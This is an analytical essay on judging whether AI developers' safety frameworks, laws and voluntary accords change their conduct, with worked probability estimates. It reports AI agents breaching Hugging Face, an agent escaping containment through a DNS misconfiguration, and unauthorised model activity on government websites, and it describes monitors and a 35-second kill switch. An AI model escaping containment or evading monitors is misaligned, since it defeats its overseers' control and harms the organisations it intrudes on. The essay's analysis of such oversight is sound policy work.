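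The baseline for comparison is version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which had already loosened an earlier rule against releasing models with more than "medium" risk. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises version 2 for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and for covering the danger from misaligned models that only OpenAI's staff use. But version 2 doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and the commentary concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

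A reader of the new version should look first at what it says about confidence in safeguards, and then at whether it keeps the exception for rivals. The reader should also check whether it includes the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. If that monitoring appears only in announcements, OpenAI can drop it without amending its framework.

### What the law and the scorecards add

California's SB 53 gives readers some help. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish any materially modified framework within 30 days, together with a justification. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and failing to follow one's own framework counts as a violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

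The law doesn't define "material", so the developer makes the first judgement about whether a change qualifies. The justification doesn't have to show that the risk is no higher than before. A developer could meet the duty to explain itself by writing that it dropped a safeguard because its rivals had none. Even so, an analyst gains a dated statement of the developer's reasons, which makes it harder for the developer to give different ones later.

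The duty also applies to the framework a developer publishes under the law, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) uses its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. Either company might therefore rewrite its main policy without having to justify the change under SB 53, as long as its legal document stayed accurate, so an analyst should compare the main policy with the legal document.

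Scorecards save readers some of this work. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers in several areas. SaferAI, whose cyber models were discussed earlier, rates how well developers manage risk. Both organisations assess every company on the same questions, so readers can see whether a clause one developer advertises is standard practice, or whether the whole industry has left something out.

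An overall grade can hide the kind of exchange that Anthropic made. Suppose a scorecard gives marks out of ten in four areas, and a company drops its promise to pause but starts publishing detailed reports. Its mark falls from 8 to 3 for limits on development, stays at 6 for safeguards, rises from 4 to 8 for reporting, and rises from 3 to 4 for outside review. The average is 5.25 both before and after. Whether the exchange made anyone safer depends on how likely the company was to pause and on what people do with the reports, and the average measures neither. A company can also raise its marks for written policy by writing a better document and changing nothing else.

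## Checking whether conduct changed

A developer can publish the same policy whether or not it intends to follow it, so the text is weak evidence that its conduct has changed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has become more careful. A more careful developer would publish a stricter policy 90% of the time, and an unchanged one would still do so 70% of the time because publishing takes little effort and pleases regulators. Seeing the policy then raises the analyst's probability only to 56%. Delaying a profitable model is stronger evidence. If a more careful developer would do this 30% of the time and an unchanged one 3% of the time, seeing a delay raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

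Developers also delay for ordinary reasons. If 15% of developers whose conduct hasn't changed would delay because the product wasn't ready and call it caution, the same delay raises the probability that conduct changed only to 67%.

### What each sign costs

The table lists signs of changed conduct, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Sign | Cost to the actor | How to produce it without changing much |
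|---|---|---|
| Statements | Almost nothing | Announce an intention and never act on it |
| Published documents | Staff time, and embarrassment or legal trouble after a breach | Describe existing practice |
| Staff moved | Salaries, and slower work elsewhere | Rename a team |
| Compute spent | Chips that could train or run other models | Count spending that was planned anyway |
| Releases delayed | Lost sales, and ground lost to rivals | Present a technical delay as a safety decision |
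| Outsiders given access | Loss of control over bad news | Choose a friendly auditor and limit what it can see |
| Penalties paid | Money, and an official finding of fault | Pay and carry on |

Whether a fine or a delay costs a developer more can vary from case to case. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual sales loses $100 million for every week it delays a model. A fine of 3% of annual sales, which the EU's AI Act allows, would cost it $1.2 billion, as much as a 12-week delay. A $1 million penalty under California's SB 53 would cost it less than a two-hour delay.

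Staff moves are hard to interpret without knowing who took over the work. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of OpenAI's preparedness work had left the role weeks earlier, less than a year after taking it over. OpenAI said it had spread the work across several teams. That could mean that more people were working on it, or that nobody was clearly responsible. On the day of the report, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which did not disclose the staff change.

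### Scoring the promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

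The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its main text gives 22.9%. The paper's other figures support 17%, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators and the other two companies with any points can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

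These scores can be too low, because a zero only means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything. The scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

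Companies were generally more likely to meet commitments that were easy to carry out. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. Ease doesn't fully explain which commitments companies met, though, since none met the fairly easy one to help citizens understand AI.

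None of this shows that the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect, researchers would need scores from before the signing and scores for similar companies that never signed. For example, if signatories' scores had risen from 40% to 53% while the other companies' scores rose from 30% to 40%, the commitments could account for about 3 of the 13 points.

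### After Seoul

The commitments that 16 developers signed in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because they centred on safety frameworks, and anyone can see whether a company has published one. In February 2025, before the next summit in Paris, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the company's progress. Its section on frontier risk begins with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. So OpenAI had the main document it had promised, but the promise can't have caused it to write the first version. The summit may have had more influence on companies that had no framework at the time.

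A framework can also meet the commitment on paper and then change. Some press coverage claims that nine of twelve companies set thresholds and later moved them. The twelve may be Anthropic and the 11 companies that Williams and Freund count as having adopted frameworks after it. The figure of nine can't be confirmed until someone names the companies and compares their old and new thresholds. The count would also need to separate thresholds that companies loosened from those they tightened or only clarified.

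Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite are two well-documented cases of loosening. Fortune reported that, after its rewrite, OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with safeguards. These cases show that companies can move their thresholds, but not how often they do.

### OpenAI after July 2026

After its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took several steps that look expensive. These steps are evidence that a written policy works if the policy caused them, but if the breach did, OpenAI might have taken them without a policy.

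| Step | Likely cause | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| July: halts research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Incident | OpenAI acted immediately after the breach |
| August: monitors all use of Astra with tools | Policy, helped by the incident | The step followed a finding under the Preparedness Framework |
| August: pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest run | Both | OpenAI names both, and used the time to secure its research systems |
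| September: stops training and evaluating its most capable models | Incident | A model had just got around the company's internet restrictions |
| Autumn: withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety tests, under a standard OpenAI has not specified | OpenAI says it needed more time to meet its standards |
| October onwards: trains frontier models without live internet access | Incidents | OpenAI rebuilt its systems after July and closed a further gap after September |

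The second row offers the strongest evidence that a policy changed conduct. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it extended its monitoring under the framework's clause on safeguards during development. Astra had played no part in the breach, so the clause probably changed what OpenAI did. But OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring because of the breach, and without that work the clause might have led to a less extensive safeguard.

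OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both causes of the August pause. The company also said that its new measures were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The dates give this claim some support, though a company has an interest in presenting a reaction as foresight.

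#### How much the monitoring costs

The monitoring's 20% overhead, which The Next Web also reported, applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, not to all its computing power. If a company used 40% of its computing power for inference (running a model to produce output) and monitored half of that, the monitoring would add 4% to its total use. OpenAI didn't give either share in its August post, so outsiders can't work out the real figure. It also warned that the overhead varies substantially from one kind of work to another.

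The cost has probably grown since. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model with tools, at what it called significant compute cost. Because that expense rises with every sale, the monitoring is a better sign of lasting change than a pause, which ends after a few weeks. However, only OpenAI can confirm that the monitors are still running.

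#### The September pause

In September, OpenAI's agent escaped through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers. On 20 September, after the escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* on the Russian news site The Insider.

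OpenAI says one of its own monitors caught the September escape, whereas the company had taken eight days to notice the July breach. If so, this is one of the better signs that its conduct changed. But the escape also shows that two months of expensive rebuilding had not made the system secure.

OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room to stop research work quickly. Every job gets an identifier, and jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case. Before producing output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to run. A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. For frontier research, the software refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down.

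The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor orders the stop. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. So a job could run for another hour before anyone stopped it, unless the monitor ordered the stop itself, as Control Room allows. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

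#### The withheld model, and OpenAI's word

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, having planned to release it in October. In its account of 18 November, OpenAI cites the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can see that the model isn't on sale, but they can't see the test results or whether the model improved on Astra enough to be worth selling.

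The November account also describes how OpenAI's safeguards differ by stage. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sealed environments and monitoring. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls around it. OpenAI says it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. It also says its new requirements slow releases, but outsiders have no record of the release dates it would otherwise have chosen.

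The evidence for the July breach is much stronger because Hugging Face itself disclosed the intrusion and outside investigators studied OpenAI's records. OpenAI supplied the lengths of the pauses, the cost of monitoring and the results of the escape tests. It also claimed in its 30 November essay that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) puts it. A pause costs less than it seems to if the company can use the idle chips for something else.

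OpenAI is more believable when it publishes things that embarrass it. The publications listed on its *Safety Systems* page include six reports on misaligned models and an account of unauthorised activity by its models on Australian government websites. A company that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to publish these unless it expected someone else to reveal them first.

### What the EU has done with its powers

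A law can also leave conduct unchanged if companies don't expect anyone to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the developer with $40 billion in sales put the chance of a maximum fine at 10%, its expected loss would be $120 million, little more than the cost of delaying its model for a week.

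The Commission's AI Office quickly began requesting information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. It asked about their security measures, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额* reports that the office sent these requests because it considered the companies' earlier, voluntary explanations insufficient.

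The Commission has announced no further enforcement against the two companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both, perhaps not until January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The procedure for fines is also still in draft. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

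The Commission may not have power over the conduct that matters most here. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models that are already on the market, and the models in these incidents were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If that reading survives a legal challenge, the Act gives developers a reason to contain their models, but it lets the Commission intervene only after a model has escaped.

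Opening proceedings would be politically difficult for the Commission because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Doing so would therefore be better evidence of serious enforcement than sending another round of letters.

The law's clearest effect so far is on documents. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said its Preparedness Framework, including practices that go beyond the law, remained the foundation. A document like this makes it easier for a regulator to catch a company breaking its own rules, but it isn't evidence that the company started doing anything new.

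### What has happened under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into systems;
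- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

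The government's first steps were organisational. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed on deadlines, which The Jerusalem Post lists in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will implement the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

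These dates improve on the commitments of 2023 because anyone can check whether they are met. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. But the Accord has the same four layers for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so each company can choose an auditor it likes and agree on a narrow set of questions.

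Some signatories can meet much of the Accord with what they already have. OpenAI, for example, has a board committee for safety and staff who monitor its models. The external auditor is the part most likely to be new, because outsiders have mostly worked with developers for single tests or investigations. By early December the companies had agreed to hire auditors, but agreeing to hire them is not yet a change in conduct.

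### A test for the next six months

Writing down now what to expect under each possibility can make an analyst less tempted to explain everything afterwards. The table lists these expectations for early June 2027.

| Where to look | If conduct has changed | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's written rules | The new Preparedness Framework requires the monitoring and offline training that OpenAI introduced in 2026 | The safeguards appear only in blog posts, or OpenAI drops them when a rival catches up |
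| OpenAI's next pause | OpenAI stops work because of a test result, before anything has gone wrong | Every pause follows an incident |
| OpenAI's monitors | Outsiders test them and publish how many staged attacks they miss | All new figures come from OpenAI |
| The Accord | Named auditors see unreleased models, report faults and check the repairs | Auditors confirm that each company has the procedures it says it has |
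| The EU | The Commission opens proceedings, or explains publicly why the replies satisfied it | It sends more requests and announces no decision |

The table omits EU fines because investigations often take more than six months, so the absence of a fine by June would mean little. Meeting the Accord's December and January deadlines would also be weak evidence, since a company that only wanted to look cooperative would meet them too.

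The auditors' reports should be more informative. Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that the Accord has changed a company's conduct. Suppose also that the chance of an auditor publicly reporting a serious fault by June is 40% if conduct has changed and 5% if it hasn't. Such a report would raise the analyst's probability to 77%. If no report appears, the probability falls only to 21%, because even a good auditor may need longer or lack permission to publish.

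Incidents are another check. OpenAI had two escapes serious enough to halt training in the five months from July to November. At that rate, it would average 2.4 in six months, with about a 9% chance of having none. If there were no such escapes until June, that would therefore be some evidence of better containment, provided OpenAI still reports its failures. But two escapes are too few to estimate the rate with any confidence. If the true rate were half as high, the chance of six months without one would be 30% even with no improvement.

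## Estimating what a change does to the risk

The effect of a policy change is the risk without it minus the risk with it, for the same period and the same definition of catastrophe. If the ten-year chance of a catastrophe would be 5% without a rule and 4.5% with it, the rule's effect is half a percentage point. A negative effect means that the change increased the risk. A developer can change its conduct at great expense and have an effect close to zero.

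Only one of these two futures will happen, so nobody can observe both figures. An analyst has to estimate the difference from parts that are easier to judge.

### Breaking the effect into factors

Five quantities multiply to give the direct effect:

- the risk on the path that the policy addresses, such as loss of control;
- coverage, the share of developers that the policy applies to;
- added conduct, the share of the required conduct that those developers would not have adopted anyway;
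- effectiveness, the fraction of the risk that the measure removes when a developer carries it out in full;
- duration, the share of the period for which the measure lasts.

Suppose the baseline risk is 5% over ten years and half of it lies on the path addressed. The table compares two invented policies.

| Factor | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on the path | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Coverage | 0.3 | 0.6 |
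| Added conduct | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Effectiveness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Duration | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Direct effect | 0.03 percentage points | 0.48 percentage points |
| Effect as a share of the baseline | 0.6% | 9.6% |

The strong policy has 16 times the effect of the weak one, although none of its factors is more than 2.5 times as large. Overestimates multiply in the same way, so someone who overestimates each of the last four factors by 25% will overestimate the effect by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4.

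Coverage and duration are easy to miscount because they are shares of the total risk, not of the number of developers or years. A measure that applies to three of ten developers has a coverage of 0.3 if all ten are equally dangerous, but 0.8 if those three train the most capable models and account for 80% of the risk. Similarly, a measure that lasts four years out of ten has a duration of more than 0.4 if those are the most dangerous years.

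Neither policy is pivotal under the earlier threshold of one percentage point over ten years. An analyst could instead express the threshold as a share of the baseline risk. The strong policy changes the risk by 9.6% of the baseline, so it would be pivotal at a 5% threshold but narrowly miss a 10% one. The analyst therefore has to fix the threshold before seeing the result.

The direct effect leaves out what other developers do in response. Some may copy the policy, which adds to the effect, and others may take on the risk that the first developer gave up, which subtracts from it:

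total effect = direct effect + imitation − displacement

If imitation raises the weak policy's coverage from 0.3 to 0.5, the policy reduces risk by a further 0.02 points. But if customers and researchers also move to a less careful rival, and that rival speeds up as a result, this might add 0.06 points of risk. The net reduction would then be 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.01 points, so the policy would slightly raise the risk even though it worked as intended at every developer that adopted it.

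### When the baseline drops out

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptical group put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. With the sceptics' baseline, the weak policy removes 0.0006 percentage points of risk and the strong one removes 0.0096. With the concerned group's baseline, they remove 0.15 and 2.4 points. The strong policy removes 16 times as much risk in both cases, because each policy removes a fixed share of the baseline. A government that can afford only one of them therefore doesn't need to settle which baseline is right before choosing.

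The baseline doesn't cancel when the policies act on different paths. Suppose the sceptics and the concerned group both put the risk from misuse at 0.2%, but the sceptics put the risk from loss of control at 0.1% and the concerned group puts it at 25%. A biosecurity measure that cuts the misuse risk by a tenth removes 0.02 percentage points by both groups' estimates. A containment measure that cuts the loss-of-control risk by a hundredth removes 0.001 points by the sceptics' estimate and 0.25 points by the concerned group's. The two groups therefore rank the measures in opposite orders.

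Whether a policy is pivotal also still depends on which side of the dispute is right. The strong policy's effect is 2.4 points by one side's estimate, which passes the one-point threshold, but 0.0096 points by the other's, which falls far short.

### What Anthropic promised, and what it did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow the rate at which AI models become more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the access of an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed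 only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that the company had promised to let others watch it, but that every step that would slow it down depended on somebody else.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei went further than he had promised. He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. When a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. He asked Congress to require all frontier developers to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days.

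His case starts from the claim that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can reduce the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

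thezvi finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this, or of how Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. That gap matters to an estimate, because it concerns effectiveness. Six weeks of extra care is worth a good deal if careful engineering can solve the problem and very little if it can't.

### The six-week delay

One of the two ways a delay reduces risk is that dangerous models arrive later. If Anthropic did everything six weeks later than planned, a ten-year period would contain six fewer weeks of exposure to its newest models, a reduction of about 1.2%. If Anthropic accounts for a quarter of a 2.5% path risk, the delay removes roughly 0.007 percentage points of risk. The figure would be higher if most of the risk fell near the end of the decade, because the delay would then remove some of the riskiest weeks.

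The other way is through the work people do in the meantime. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is also setting up new computing systems to protect model weights from theft. The staff moves could well matter more than the delay, because they continue after January.

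The next table gives invented low and high values for each factor when the delay and the safety work are combined, again with 2.5% on the path.

| Factor | Low | High | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.25 | How much of the risk comes from Anthropic's models |
| Added conduct | 0.3 | 0.9 | Whether training would have slipped anyway |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.2 | Whether the 18,000 issues were trivial or serious |
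| Duration | 0.2 | 0.8 | Whether the staff stay in their new jobs |
| Direct effect | 0.0008 points | 0.09 points | |

The high estimate is 120 times the low one, but even the high one is less than a tenth of the one-point threshold. The verdict doesn't depend much on the invented values, because even perfect, permanent and wholly new measures by Anthropic could remove only the quarter of the path risk that comes from Anthropic. On a 5% baseline, that quarter is 0.625 points, so nothing Anthropic does alone on this path can be pivotal by that threshold. On the concerned group's 25% baseline, it is about 3.1 points, so a very effective measure could be pivotal.

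Added conduct is the hardest factor for outsiders to check. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is good enough to go ahead. The post reports that the stock market listing documents Anthropic filed on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, as the post concedes. But in that case the 30 November news mostly announced a decision Anthropic had already made, and an analyst who treats the essay as the cause of the delay will date the change wrongly.

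Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. If so, it compares well with OpenAI's pauses, most of which followed an incident. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that time.

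Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause affects a different path to catastrophe, and the size of its effect is hard to judge because the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

### The 14-day wait

At the current pace, the waiting period slows research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster than the one it replaces. Researchers who use the old model for another 14 days then lose a little over one day of progress, and a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, sets them back about a week.

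The calculation changes if AI models come to build their own successors. METR, which began assessing Anthropic under an October agreement, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Amodei says that current models cannot yet build a successor without people but may be able to soon. If each model could build the next in ten days, there would be about 36 generations in a year with no wait, 15 if each model had to wait 14 days before starting on the next, and four if it had to wait 75 days. The rule slows development most when development is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule's effectiveness is therefore close to zero now but could be high later, if Anthropic still has the rule by then. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes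 that he presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The wait is also meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps shape the next one. Fourteen days would have been enough to spot the July breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI noticed after eight days, but it may not be enough to discover that a model is hiding its aims.

Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. The boundary is blurred, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* made a more general objection to the speed limit that Amodei floated in September. The arms treaties he cited as a precedent limited missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions.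 A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of improvement, because an evaluator needs only the date training ended and logs of what staff used the model for, but the evaluator has to be inside the company to see them. thezvi reports that the developers have let evaluators in but, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

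### Who copies, and who speeds up

Since Anthropic's direct effect is small, most of Amodei's case depends on other companies copying its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can create similar pressure.

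The best evidence for this is from September. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reports that on the day of Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commitment to independent evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI might have done so without the essay, because Altman added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks. If thezvi is right about access, no one has copied the practice as fully as OpenAI copied the promise.

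The evidence on displacement is no better. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but it might have released them on the same dates whatever Anthropic did. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win its customers, investors and best researchers. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-player race in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its supply of chips does not end it. If the real race works like this, Anthropic would reduce displacement more by publishing alarming evidence about its models than by delaying them.

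Amodei writes that a company at the front can pull others up with more force, but he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. Some former supporters think the acceleration outweighs the pull. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day it went public. These critics compare the current situation with a world where Anthropic never joined the race, but the effect of the November delay has to be measured against a world where Anthropic exists and carries on as planned. Someone can therefore consistently think that the company has increased the risk overall and that the delay reduces it.

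AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. This definition makes displacement easier to see. If Google reaches the level in March whether or not Anthropic delays, Anthropic's delay has not paced the frontier, though it may still make Anthropic's own model safer.

### A law, or an agreement between companies

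A law could extend coverage from one developer to every developer in the United States. Amodei proposes five elements: risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and limits on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't specify the thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them.

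These elements differ greatly in how much they would change what developers do. thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so a bare duty to test would change little for them. He also doubts that any rule on risk reports could stop an unwilling company from complying with empty paperwork. A power to block a training run would change much more, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power in one place. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, objects to this concentration. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei says a lot about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down, and that rules for frontier developers let the incumbents write the rules and keep new competitors out.

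The expected effect of asking for a law is the law's effect multiplied by the change in its chance of passing. If the law would do as much as the strong policy, 0.48 points, and the essay raises its chance of passing from 10% to 12%, the expected effect is 0.02 × 0.48, or about 0.01 points. That is more than the direct effect of the delay near the low end of its range, and the essay required Anthropic to give up much less. The essay could also lower the law's chance of passing if lawmakers come to see the proposal as self-interested. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions, but *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the Democrats' victories in the November elections could revive efforts to pass safety rules.

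Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a rival proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to raise those limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. Their reason, quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November, so its timing is not evidence of imitation.

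OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. It is useful because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity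 limit while its model became much more dangerous in use.

The same article lists what the proposal leaves open: where the first limit would be, who would verify it, and what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal could eventually cover more developers than an American law would, since foreign ones could join. For now it adds almost nothing to what developers already do, apart from OpenAI's commitment to publish its perplexity figures. Amodei has welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, and a legal threshold would need a measure like that. The two proposals differ mainly in whether the decision would be made by agreement among developers, as OpenAI proposes, or by law, as Amodei proposes.

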